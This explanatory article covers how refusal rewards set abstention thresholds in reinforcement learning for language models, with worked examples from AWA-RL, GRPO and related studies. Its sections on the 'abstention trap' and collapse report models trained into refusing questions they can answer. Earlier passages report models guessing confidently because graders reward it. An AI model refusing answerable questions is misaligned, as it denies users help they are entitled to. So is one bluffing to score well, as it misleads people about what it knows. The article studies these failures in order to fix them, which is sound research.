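# Setting abstention thresholds for each question from a language model's estimated success rate

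## What is a query-specific abstention threshold?

A language model that lacks the answer to a factual question can produce a fluent but wrong one, which researchers call a hallucination. It can also decline to answer with a reply such as "I don't know" or "not enough information", which is called an abstention.

Developers can teach a model to abstain through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If abstaining has its own reward (the refusal reward), the size of that reward determines the abstention threshold, which is how likely the model has to be right for answering to be the better choice. The simplest schemes use one threshold for every question. A query-specific threshold varies by question, usually according to how often the model got that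 question right before abstention training began.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is asked "On which day of the week did the first Tay Bridge open?" and can either name a day or abstain. The grader gives 1 for the right day and 0 for everything else. A model with no information has a one in seven chance of being right, so guessing scores about 0.14 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still be the better choice if the chance were one in a million.

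*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to Kalai and colleagues (2025), who applied it both to training and to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the training of search agents, which are models that look up documents over several steps before they reply. When the search finds nothing useful, the agent tends to make up an answer because it gets no reward for declining. In one run with a refusal reward of zero, the agent abstained on 1.7% of the test questions and got half of its answers wrong.

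Some benchmarks now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), suspected that scoring models on accuracy alone helps to keep them unreliable, and built a test of factual recall that scores wrong answers below abstentions. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools. The company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score runs from -100 to 100, with credit for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and no penalty for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

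Some leading models still guess often by this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on the results page, so a strong model can avoid frequent guessing. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Astra's 59% is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that answered every question and got 90% right would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained on the questions it missed.

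The net score shows the trade-off better. On the results page, which predates the GPT-6.2 models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions, while Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

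### From a refusal reward to a threshold

Now keep the rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and give abstention a reward *r* between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer would be correct. The two options are then worth, on average:

- answering: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- abstaining: *r*

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is greater than *r*, so the refusal reward on this scale is also the abstention threshold. With *r* at 0.5, a blind guess at the weekday (*p* = 0.14) does worse than abstaining. A model that has narrowed the answer to two equally likely days does equally well either way, and one that is 80% sure should answer. Setting *r* to 0 restores the incentive to guess, while setting it to 1 means that answering can never do better than abstaining.

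Papers in this field use several reward scales, and the same number can mean different things on each. If a correct answer earns *C*, a wrong one *W* and an abstention *A*, then answering pays when *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W* is greater than *A*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold for any scale on which correct answers earn more than wrong ones:

threshold = (*A* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
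|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r* | 0 | *r* |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 2*r* − 1 | −1 | *r* |
| +1 | 0 | −λ | λ / (1 + λ) |

The best-known ternary (three-level) reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes these values from TruthRL, a training method by Wei and colleagues (2025), and works out the threshold. Answering has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.5. A refusal reward of zero therefore sets a threshold of 0.5, although it sets no threshold on the scale of 1 and 0. Doubling every reward and subtracting 1 converts that scale into this one, so a refusal reward of *r* becomes 2*r* − 1. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) that uses this conversion. The user states a risk score *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns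 2*t* − 1, so the model needs more confidence to answer a riskier question.

Another way to move the threshold is to leave abstention at zero and change the penalty λ for a wrong answer, as Che and colleagues do. A penalty of 1 gives 0.5, and their example of 4.5 gives about 0.82. (Statisticians know the resulting policy as Chow's rule.)

The reasoning above describes what would be best for an agent that knew its own *p* and maximised its average reward. A language model in training does neither directly. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm uses the rewards to compute a small change to the model.

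### How GRPO uses the reward

Most of the methods in question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. For each training question it works as follows:

1. The model produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. Pan and colleagues use eight.
2. A grader, often another language model, marks each rollout as correct, wrong or an abstention and assigns the reward.
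3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It clips the size of each adjustment, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

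Suppose that of eight rollouts on the Tay Bridge question, two are correct, four are wrong and two abstain. With *r* at 0.5, the group mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The advantages are +1.51 for the correct rollouts, −0.90 for the wrong ones and +0.30 for the abstentions, so the update makes abstaining more likely. With *r* at 0.2, the mean falls to 0.30 and the advantage of abstaining becomes −0.24, so the update makes abstaining less likely. An abstention gets a positive advantage exactly when *r* is greater than the share of correct answers among the group's rollouts that answered. Here that share is two of six, or one third, which lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

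Converting all the rewards to another scale, as in the first and third rows of the table above, doesn't change the advantages, because the subtraction in the formula removes any constant and the division removes any common factor. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, none is better than the group average, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

### Three probabilities for one question

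So far *p* has stood for "the probability that the answer would be correct". At least three numbers fit that description, and much of the disagreement about query-specific rewards arises because methods use different ones.

The prior success rate is the share of a model's attempts at a question that were correct before abstention training. Zhang and colleagues measure it by running a saved version of the model that never abstains on every question in the training set. If that version gives the correct day for the Tay Bridge question in 4 of 16 attempts, the prior success rate is 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 even if the model later improves.

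The current success rate is the chance that the model, at this point in training, would answer correctly if it tried. Suppose the model is a search agent that has become better at searching. In 40% of its attempts it now finds a newspaper notice of the opening, and it then answers correctly 95% of the time. In the other 60% it finds nothing and can only guess. Its current success rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.47. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so Pan and colleagues estimate it from the group of rollouts that GRPO already produces. They divide the number of correct answers by the total number of correct and wrong answers, leaving out abstentions. For the group of eight above, the estimate is one third, based on only six attempts.

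Another quantity is the model's confidence after it has seen the evidence in one attempt. This should be about 0.95 if it has seen the notice and about 0.14 if it hasn't. Che and colleagues make this distinction in their notation. Each question has a probability of being answered correctly, the model observes an internal signal, and the best decision depends on the expected probability given that signal.

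The derivation of the threshold applies to this last number because the model decides whether to answer at the end of an attempt. With *r* at 0.5, the search agent should answer when it finds the notice and abstain when it does not. This earns an average of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.68, compared with 0.50 for always abstaining and about 0.47 for always answering. An agent that used only its current success rate of 0.47 would always abstain, even when it had found the notice.

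Making *r* a function of the prior success rate gives each training question its own, query-specific threshold. AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the method of Zhang and colleagues, sets *r* higher for questions that the model rarely answered correctly beforehand and adjusts it further during training.

Even with a fixed *r*, the model abstains more on hard questions, because its confidence falls below the threshold more often. Raising *r* on those questions also requires the model to be more confident before it answers. With the same evidence and the same 60% confidence, it might then do best to answer an easy question and decline a hard one.

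### Measuring the result

Measuring a threshold's effect on a model requires counting at least its correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Here are the counts for two invented models on the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct / all questions) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Coverage (answered / all questions) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
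| Precision (correct / answered) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is coverage multiplied by precision. Model B gives 5 fewer correct answers than Model A and 35 fewer wrong ones, yet a ranking by accuracy puts Model A first. On the scale of +1, 0 and −1, Model A scores 0 points and Model B scores 30. Precision alone would be just as misleading, because a model could reach 1.00 by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the rest.

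Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a model states, or that someone estimates for it, match how often it is right, so measuring it requires those probabilities as well as these counts. Suppose Model B gave 20 of its answers a probability of 0.6, and 12 were correct, and gave the other 40 a probability of 0.9, and 33 were correct. The first group is well calibrated, but the second is overconfident, since 33 out of 40 is about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.85, Model B would have answered those 40 questions when it should have abstained, even though it applied the threshold correctly to its own estimates.

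Two combined scores also appear in this literature. One is abstention F1, which Pan and colleagues report on AbstentionBench. This collection of datasets includes questions with no proper answer, such as those with a false premise. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean (a kind of average that stays low if either part is low) of the share of abstentions that were warranted and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The score therefore depends heavily on how the benchmark labels its questions, and a model may get no credit for abstaining on an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer.

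Zhang and colleagues propose RA-F1 ("reliability-aware F1"), the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. Model A scores 0.50 and Model B about 0.56. RA-F1 implies its own threshold, because one more answer raises the expected score roughly whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current RA-F1. For Model B that threshold is about 0.28, well below the 0.5 implied by scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. The method with the best RA-F1 may therefore answer too often for someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a correct one is good.

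## How does a prior success rate become a refusal reward?

Researchers used models' results on training questions to teach them when to abstain before anyone turned those results into a reward for each question. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model once on each question and compared its reply with the reference answer. They added "I am sure" after the answer in the training example if the reply matched and "I am unsure" if it did not, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. In a variant that needed no reference answers, they asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied replies as unsure. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers per question and used them to build a preference pair, which is two replies with one marked as better. If every answer was correct,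 the pair ranked answering above refusing, and if none was, it ranked refusing above a wrong answer. If only some were correct, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and did not include a refusal. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to score replies during reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues' method, RLKF (Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback), gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 73% precision and 32% accuracy on arithmetic. The same model reached 44% and 24% with a cautious system prompt, and training with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 gave 46% and 28%.

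Both methods discard most of what the sampling could reveal. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of earning R-Tuning's "sure" label, and RLKF builds the same kind of pair from one correct answer in ten as from nine. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, also object that labels fixed in advance can't follow a model whose abilities change during training. AWA-RL answers the first complaint by keeping the success rate as a number. It answers the second only in part, because the number stays fixed and only a correction for the whole batch changes. (AWA-RL's first author is Fengji Zhang and R-Tuning's is Hanning Zhang.)

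### Measuring the prior success rate

Zhang and colleagues take the prior success rate, *p* in the formulas below, from a "standard, abstain-free checkpoint". They do not say which checkpoint they used or how many attempts it made per question, and the model card for the trained model, Hugging Face's *AWA-RL*, also omits both details.

The rewards depend on which model made the attempts and how many it made. Zhang and colleagues train both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released and a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. A success rate from the fine-tuned version would probably be too high for the released one. More attempts let *p* vary more finely, from five possible values with four attempts to seventeen with sixteen.

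They list the computation needed to run the checkpoint on every training question as a limitation but consider it worthwhile for a faithful estimate of the model's ability. Training makes five passes through 5,000 questions with 16 rollouts per question each time, for a total of 400,000 rollouts. If the measurement also took 16 attempts per question, it would add 80,000 rollouts, or 20%.

Before choosing the 5,000 questions, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the training set and dropped every question that it got right in all its attempts or in none. They reasoned that GRPO learns nothing from such questions because every rollout gets the same reward. That is true while the model never abstains, but when a group contains both wrong answers and abstentions, the refusal reward gives the two different scores. The filter therefore removes some of the questions on which abstaining is most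 clearly the right choice.

### The base reward and the courage factor

Three operations turn *p* into a base refusal reward:

- clipped rate = max(*p*, 0.05)
- adjusted rate *p*\* = (clipped rate)^γ
- base reward = 1 − *p*\*

The floor, for which Zhang and colleagues give 0.05 as an example value, is meant to keep the model from abstaining too early on hard questions. The exponent γ, called the courage factor, is greater than 0 and at most 1. They include it because searching over several steps takes more work than refusing, so models drift towards what they call "lazy refusal". Raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it larger, so a smaller γ inflates the estimated success rate and lowers the reward for abstaining. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the highest refusal rewards to the questions that the model rarely got right.

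Suppose three questions have prior success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With γ at 0.2, the hardest question has an adjusted rate of 0.1^0.2, or about 0.63, so its base reward is about 0.37.

| Courage factor γ | Base reward, *p* = 0.1 | Base reward, *p* = 0.5 | Base reward, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With γ at 1, the base reward is 1 − *p*. Pan and colleagues derive an equivalent rule, although they estimate *p* during training. Their reward is 1 − 2*p* on a scale of +1 and −1, which converts to 1 − *p* on the scale of 1 and 0. Lowering γ reduces all three rewards and narrows the gap between the hardest and easiest questions, from 0.80 at γ = 1 to 0.35 at γ = 0.2. As γ approaches 0, every base reward approaches 0, and the model is again better off guessing.

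The floor matters more when γ is small. Without it, a question that the model never got right would have an adjusted rate of 0 for any γ, so the reward for abstaining would be 1, the same as for a correct answer. With it, the base reward for that question is 0.95 at γ = 1 and 0.45 at γ = 0.2. The floor may seldom have applied, because the filter dropped questions with no correct attempts. If *p* came from the same attempts, the floor could matter only with more than 20 attempts per question, since one correct attempt in 20 already gives a rate of 0.05.

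### The batch penalty

The base reward never changes, but the model's abstention rate does. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate in each training batch with the rate that the adjusted success rates would imply:

expected abstention rate μ = 1 − (average of *p*\* over the batch)

They put a floor of 0.05 under μ as well, to avoid dividing by zero. They then calculate the relative excess:

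*E* = (observed rate − μ) / μ

*E* is −1 when no rollout abstains. It reaches its maximum, *E*max = (1 − μ) / μ, when every rollout does. The penalty has one formula for each direction:

- if *E* is 0 or more: penalty = (*E* / *E*max) × (base reward + 1)
- if *E* is below 0: penalty = *E* × (1 − base reward)

The final refusal reward is the base reward minus the penalty. When the model abstains too little, the penalty is negative, so subtracting it raises the reward.

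The refusal reward is a weighted average of the base reward and either −1 or +1. When the model abstains too often, the weight on −1 is (observed − μ) / (1 − μ). When it abstains too rarely, the weight on +1 is (μ − observed) / μ. Zhang and colleagues chose −1 and +1 as the limits to stop the model from collapsing into always abstaining or always answering.

Suppose the three questions above make up a whole batch and γ is 0.2. The adjusted success rates average 0.827, so the expected abstention rate is about 17%. If the model abstains in 40% of its rollouts, the weight on −1 is about 0.274, and the hardest question's refusal reward is 0.726 × 0.369 − 0.274, or about −0.01. If it abstains in only 5%, the weight on +1 is about 0.711, and the same question's reward is 0.289 × 0.369 + 0.711, or about 0.82.

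| Prior success rate | Reward at 5% abstention | Reward at 17% (as expected) | Reward at 40% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

The batch term can therefore outweigh the query-specific one. Difficulty changes the reward by 0.35 between the hardest and the easiest question, while raising abstention from 5% to 40% lowers the hardest question's reward by 0.82. At 40%, all three rewards are below zero, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward than abstaining. At 5%, the model needs to be at least 72% sure before it answers, even on the easiest question, and the three thresholds lie within 0.10 of each other, which is close to having one fixed refusal reward.

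The correction also pushes harder towards abstention than away from it, although the courage factor was introduced to address lazy refusal. At this value of γ, abstaining 10 percentage points more than expected lowers the hardest question's reward by 0.17, while abstaining 10 points less raises it by 0.36.

Changing γ also changes the expected abstention rate. At γ = 1, the expected rate for the same batch is 50%, so an observed rate of 40% counts as too low, and the hardest question's reward rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

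Another problem is that the expected abstention rate differs from the rate that would maximise the base rewards. With γ at 0.2, a reward-maximising model with accurate estimates of its success rates would always abstain on the hardest question, where the reward is 0.37 for abstaining and averages 0.10 for answering. It would always answer the other two. Its abstention rate would be 33%, about twice the expected 17%, so the penalty would cut the hardest question's refusal reward from 0.37 to about 0.10, barely more than the average reward for answering. The mismatch arises because the formula for μ uses *p*\* as the probability that the model answers a question, whereas a reward-maximising model answers each question either always or never.

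### Smoothing, rounding and the citation reward

Abstention rates vary from batch to batch with the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's output. Zhang and colleagues wanted the penalty to follow lasting trends and ignore this noise, so they average *E* over time:

smoothed *E* = 0.5 × previous smoothed *E* + 0.5 × current *E*

They then round the smoothed value to the nearest 0.1 and use it in place of *E* in the penalty. Rounding keeps the penalty from changing with very small changes in behaviour.

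This slows the penalty's growth but doesn't limit its eventual size. Suppose the example batch's abstention rate starts at its expected value, then moves to 40% and stays there. The hardest question's refusal reward falls from 0.37 to about 0.17 after one batch, 0.08 after two and roughly 0 after five.

AWA-RL also rewards the agent for citing its sources, since a score of 0 for a wrong answer does not show whether the search or the reasoning failed. A judge model scores each rollout on whether its citations cover the evidence needed for the answer and on how many are redundant or irrelevant. The training code standardises each kind of reward within the group of rollouts and combines them:

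advantage = 2 × (answer or abstention reward) + 3 × (citation coverage) − 1 × (citation redundancy)

The thresholds calculated here take only the answer or abstention reward into account.

### The equivalent cutoff

Leave the batch penalty aside for a moment. Each question has its own refusal reward, but that reward depends on nothing except *p*. If the model's current success rate still equals *p*, and the model has no other evidence about a particular attempt, then answering is worth *p* and abstaining is worth 1 − *p*^γ. As *p* increases, the value of answering rises and the value of abstaining falls, so the two are equal at only one point:

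*p* = 1 − *p*^γ

The model should abstain on every question below that point and answer every question above it. Under these conditions, the query-specific rewards are equivalent to a single cutoff on the prior success rate.

At γ = 1, the cutoff is 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the equation becomes *p* + √*p* = 1, which gives a cutoff of about 0.38. At γ = 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.245, since 0.245^0.2 is about 0.755. A fixed refusal reward of 0.245 would lead to the same decisions as AWA-RL's base rewards at γ = 0.2, which are to abstain on the question with *p* = 0.1 and answer the other two. But on the question with *p* = 0.1, the expected reward for abstaining exceeds that for answering by 0.27 under AWA-RL's base reward and by only about 0.15 under the fixed one.

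Zhang and colleagues describe the balance differently, treating *p*\* as the expected reward for answering and comparing it with 1 − *p*\*. But the courage factor changes only the refusal reward, so the expected reward for answering is still *p*. The two comparisons agree at γ = 1 and diverge as γ falls.

| Courage factor γ | Cutoff comparing *p* with 1 − *p*^γ | Cutoff comparing *p*^γ with 1 − *p*^γ |
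|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.03 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

At γ = 0.2, their comparison puts the cutoff at 0.03, which is below the 0.05 floor, so a model following it would answer every question. But the models they trained at this setting, from two starting points, abstained on 19% and 25% of the test questions. These abstention rates fit a cutoff of 0.245 better, though the batch penalty may have contributed to them.

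Adding the batch penalty back changes the cutoff a lot. For the example batch at γ = 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.73 when the model abstains in 5% of its rollouts and about 0.05 when it abstains in 40%. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.125 has a smaller effect, moving the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.19.

The equivalence with a single cutoff no longer holds if the model finds evidence during an attempt, as the search agent with the newspaper notice did, or if its current success rate differs from *p*, which reinforcement learning can change considerably. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic problems in which it had to show that a conclusion did not follow from given facts and rules. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only verified answers raised the share of its attempts that passed the check from 0.77 to 0.86 on one set of problems and from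 0.66 to 0.77 on a harder set. They also studied other tasks, including abstention on school mathematics. In some conditions, models kept attempting the problems even though their success rate before training implied that they would stop, because the rate rose soon enough.

With AWA-RL, such changes mean that two questions can have the same current success rate but different best decisions. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the model would now get each of two questions right 25% of the time. The first had a prior success rate of 0.2, which gives a base refusal reward of about 0.28, so the model should abstain. The second had a prior success rate of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.13, so the model should answer.

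## Does the training algorithm preserve the threshold that the reward sets?

The thresholds so far come from comparing average rewards, but GRPO trains the model on advantages. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the threshold, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can. In some groups, the division makes the size of the refusal reward irrelevant.

### What the group does to a refusal reward

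Take a group with *c* correct answers, *w* wrong answers and *a* abstentions, which earn 1, 0 and *r*. The group mean is (*c* + *a* × *r*) / (*c* + *w* + *a*). Subtracting it from the reward for abstaining gives:

(*r* × (*c* + *w*) − *c*) / (*c* + *w* + *a*)

This confirms the earlier rule that abstaining gets a positive advantage only when *r* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *w*), the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the advantage's sign. So within a single group, GRPO compares *r* with an estimate of the current success rate, as it should.

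Suppose a group of 16 responses has 4 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, so one third of the attempted answers are correct. With a courage factor of 0.2, AWA-RL's base reward for abstaining is 0.37 on a question with a prior success rate of 0.1 and 0.02 on one with a rate of 0.9. The advantage of abstaining is about +0.07 on the first question and −0.55 on the second. The query-specific reward therefore slightly encourages abstention on the first question and clearly discourages it on the second, as intended.

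Now suppose that no rollout is correct. The standard deviation is then *r* × √(*w* × *a*) / (*w* + *a*), and an abstention's distance from the mean is *r* × *w* / (*w* + *a*). The refusal reward cancels out:

advantage of abstaining = √(*w* / *a*), for every positive *r*

The same thing happens when no rollout is wrong, where the advantage of abstaining is −√(*c* / *a*) for every *r* below 1. If a group contains only two different rewards, the division removes the distance between them and keeps only their order, so the size of *r* matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

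| Group of 16 | Advantage of abstaining, *r* = 0.02 | Advantage of abstaining, *r* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 8 wrong, 4 abstaining | −0.55 | +0.07 |
| 12 wrong, 4 abstaining | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 15 wrong, 1 abstaining | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| 12 correct, 4 abstaining | −1.73 | −1.73 |

(Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so a refusal reward very close to zero would have a smaller effect.)

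Groups with no correct answer can shift the threshold even when they are a minority. Suppose the model gets a question right in 10% of its attempts, *r* is 0.05, and one of the 16 rollouts abstains. Answering earns twice as much as abstaining on average, so training should discourage abstention. But in about 21% of such groups, the other 15 rollouts are all wrong, and the abstention has an advantage of +3.87. In the remaining groups its advantage is negative but small, usually between −0.06 and −0.47. Its average advantage across all groups is about +0.64, so training encourages abstention.

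In this situation, the average stays positive for any success rate below about 0.16, which is about three times the intended threshold of 0.05. High thresholds fall instead, so a refusal reward of 0.95 gives a threshold of about 0.84. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, both thresholds would stay at the values set by the reward.

### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues saw the effect of these groups when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell, and they report that such runs often end with the model abstaining on every question. When they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstention soon disappeared and accuracy rose.

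To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sorted groups of rollouts by the outcomes they contained, using Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of questions. A model can learn when to abstain only from groups that contain both abstentions and answers. Among these groups, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated. There, abstention has a positive advantage whenever its reward exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. Abstention therefore spreads before the model has much chance to find and reinforce correct answers, a problem the researchers call the "abstention trap". Once every rollout in a group abstains, the model stops learning from that question.

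In the final results, the models abstained much more often, but not on every question. On NaturalQuestions, the Llama model trained with these fixed rewards abstained on 54% of the questions, compared with 6% for the original model when its prompt allowed abstention. For Qwen, abstention rose from 32.5% to 83%, and the share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

Making the refusal reward smaller on easy questions can't fix this, because in a group with no correct answers, a reward of 0.02 has the same effect as one of 0.37. Only a reward of zero or less changes the outcome. KARL and TIAR instead change the rewards or the advantages as training progresses.

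AWA-RL gives the threshold some protection. Its filter drops questions that the model never got right, although a question with a success rate of 0.1 still produces no correct answer in 12 attempts 28% of the time. Its batch penalty can push refusal rewards below zero when the model abstains too often. In a group with 12 wrong answers and 4 abstentions, lowering *r* from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to −1.73. The penalty changes gradually from batch to batch, but in these groups the advantage changes abruptly when *r* crosses zero.

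### Why abstention spreads to answerable questions

The trap accounts for abstention on questions that the model gets wrong. It doesn't fully explain why the model would also stop answering questions that it gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on GRPO's division. They prove that training can drive a model towards abstaining on everything, even when the best policy would answer many questions. In their model this requires three conditions:

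- Answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining on every question.
- All questions share the parameters that turn the model's confidence into a decision, and the confidence signal has a limited range.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, as opposed to a developer applying a cutoff afterwards.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and an abstention scores 0. These rewards set the threshold at a success rate of about 0.82. The model's success rate is 0.25 on 80% of the questions and 0.95 on the other 20%. A model that answers every question loses about 2.36 points per question on average, and one that always abstains scores 0. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which scores about 0.15 points per question on average.

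Most of the early learning signal comes from hard questions, and it consistently lowers the model's chance of answering them. Because the questions share parameters, the chance of answering easy questions falls too. If each question had its own parameter, easy questions would not be affected in this way, and Che and colleagues show that the model would then end up close to the correct threshold.

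Once the model rarely answers, it rarely receives the rewards that would train it to answer again. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of answering. This is 0.25 when *s* is one half, about 0.01 when *s* is 1% and about 0.0001 when *s* is 0.01%. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, so a developer watching only the reward curve would see steady improvement. The gap to 0 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / training time.

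The KL penalty works against this because the reference copy answers most questions, but its gradient contains the same factor, *s* × (1 − *s*), so it shrinks together with the reward gradient. The penalty is averaged over the model's current outputs, so it stays small even when the model has almost stopped answering.

The KL penalty stays finite even if the model always abstains. If the reference model answers 88% of all questions, the KL divergence of a model that always abstains is ln(1 / 0.12), or about 2.1. Developers typically multiply this by a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points, while the model in the example gains about 2 points by no longer answering. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but standard training doesn't do that.

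In AWA-RL, Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and instead kept the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, above 0.4. Che and colleagues show that an ordinary entropy bonus fades in the same way as the KL penalty. AWA-RL adjusts the strength of its bonus to keep entropy above the minimum, but an agent could probably meet that minimum by varying its reasoning and search queries while always abstaining at the end.

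### The collapse in Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. To meet the first condition, they built a training mixture in which the model's success rate was between 0.15 and 0.35 on 80% of the questions and at least 0.90 on the rest. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could directly read the chance that it would answer. Their training algorithm subtracts a mean but doesn't divide by a standard deviation, which rules out GRPO's division as the cause.

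They then measured the smaller model on 500 easy questions that it had not trained on. In all three runs, its median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions that it could answer.

Che and colleagues isolated the cause with a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. In this run, the median on the easy questions was 1.000 at every measurement. At the end of training, the reward signal in the collapsed models was exactly zero on a fixed test batch, and the pull of the KL penalty was below 0.0000000002. The reward signal in the control was 108 on the same scale.

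The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median returned to 1.0 by the end.

The theory predicts such an escape, because the model slowly learns from its few remaining answers to separate easy questions from hard ones. It also predicts that the time to escape grows exponentially with the separation the model needs, so a modest difference between models can determine whether they recover within a realistic number of training steps. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps. The larger model recovered only partly, with an average probability of 0.65 of answering the easy questions, and this result comes from a single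 run.

These experiments show that a real language model can collapse in this way, but they made collapse easy because the questions came in two widely separated groups and refusal took one token. Che and colleagues did not test search agents, which decide whether to answer after several rounds of reading and write their refusals in ordinary text. Their analysis also leaves out common features of training code, such as clipping.

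### The threshold when answers are rare

GRPO's division adds another distortion once the model has nearly stopped answering. If the chance of answering a question is well below 1 in 16, a group of 16 that contains any answer usually contains just one. That answer's advantage is +√15 (about 3.87) if it is correct and −√15 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. The average advantage of answering is therefore positive only when the success rate is above 0.5.

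In the example with a penalty of 4.5, the threshold therefore moves from 0.82 to 0.5. Training then encourages the model to answer questions with success rates between those two values, although the penalty should discourage it. When answers to these questions are common, training does discourage them. A model that could adjust its answering rate for each question separately would settle in between, answering these questions with a probability of roughly 1 / group size, so the rate would depend on the group size the developer chose.

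Che and colleagues confirmed the cancellation by enumerating every possible group for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also trained a small decision layer on top of an unchanged Qwen model and found that the penalty had no effect on the average update when answers were rare. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate below which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

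Some training systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones until the batch is full. This doesn't help, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update anyway. Che and colleagues show that the expected effect of the reward per rollout stays the same.

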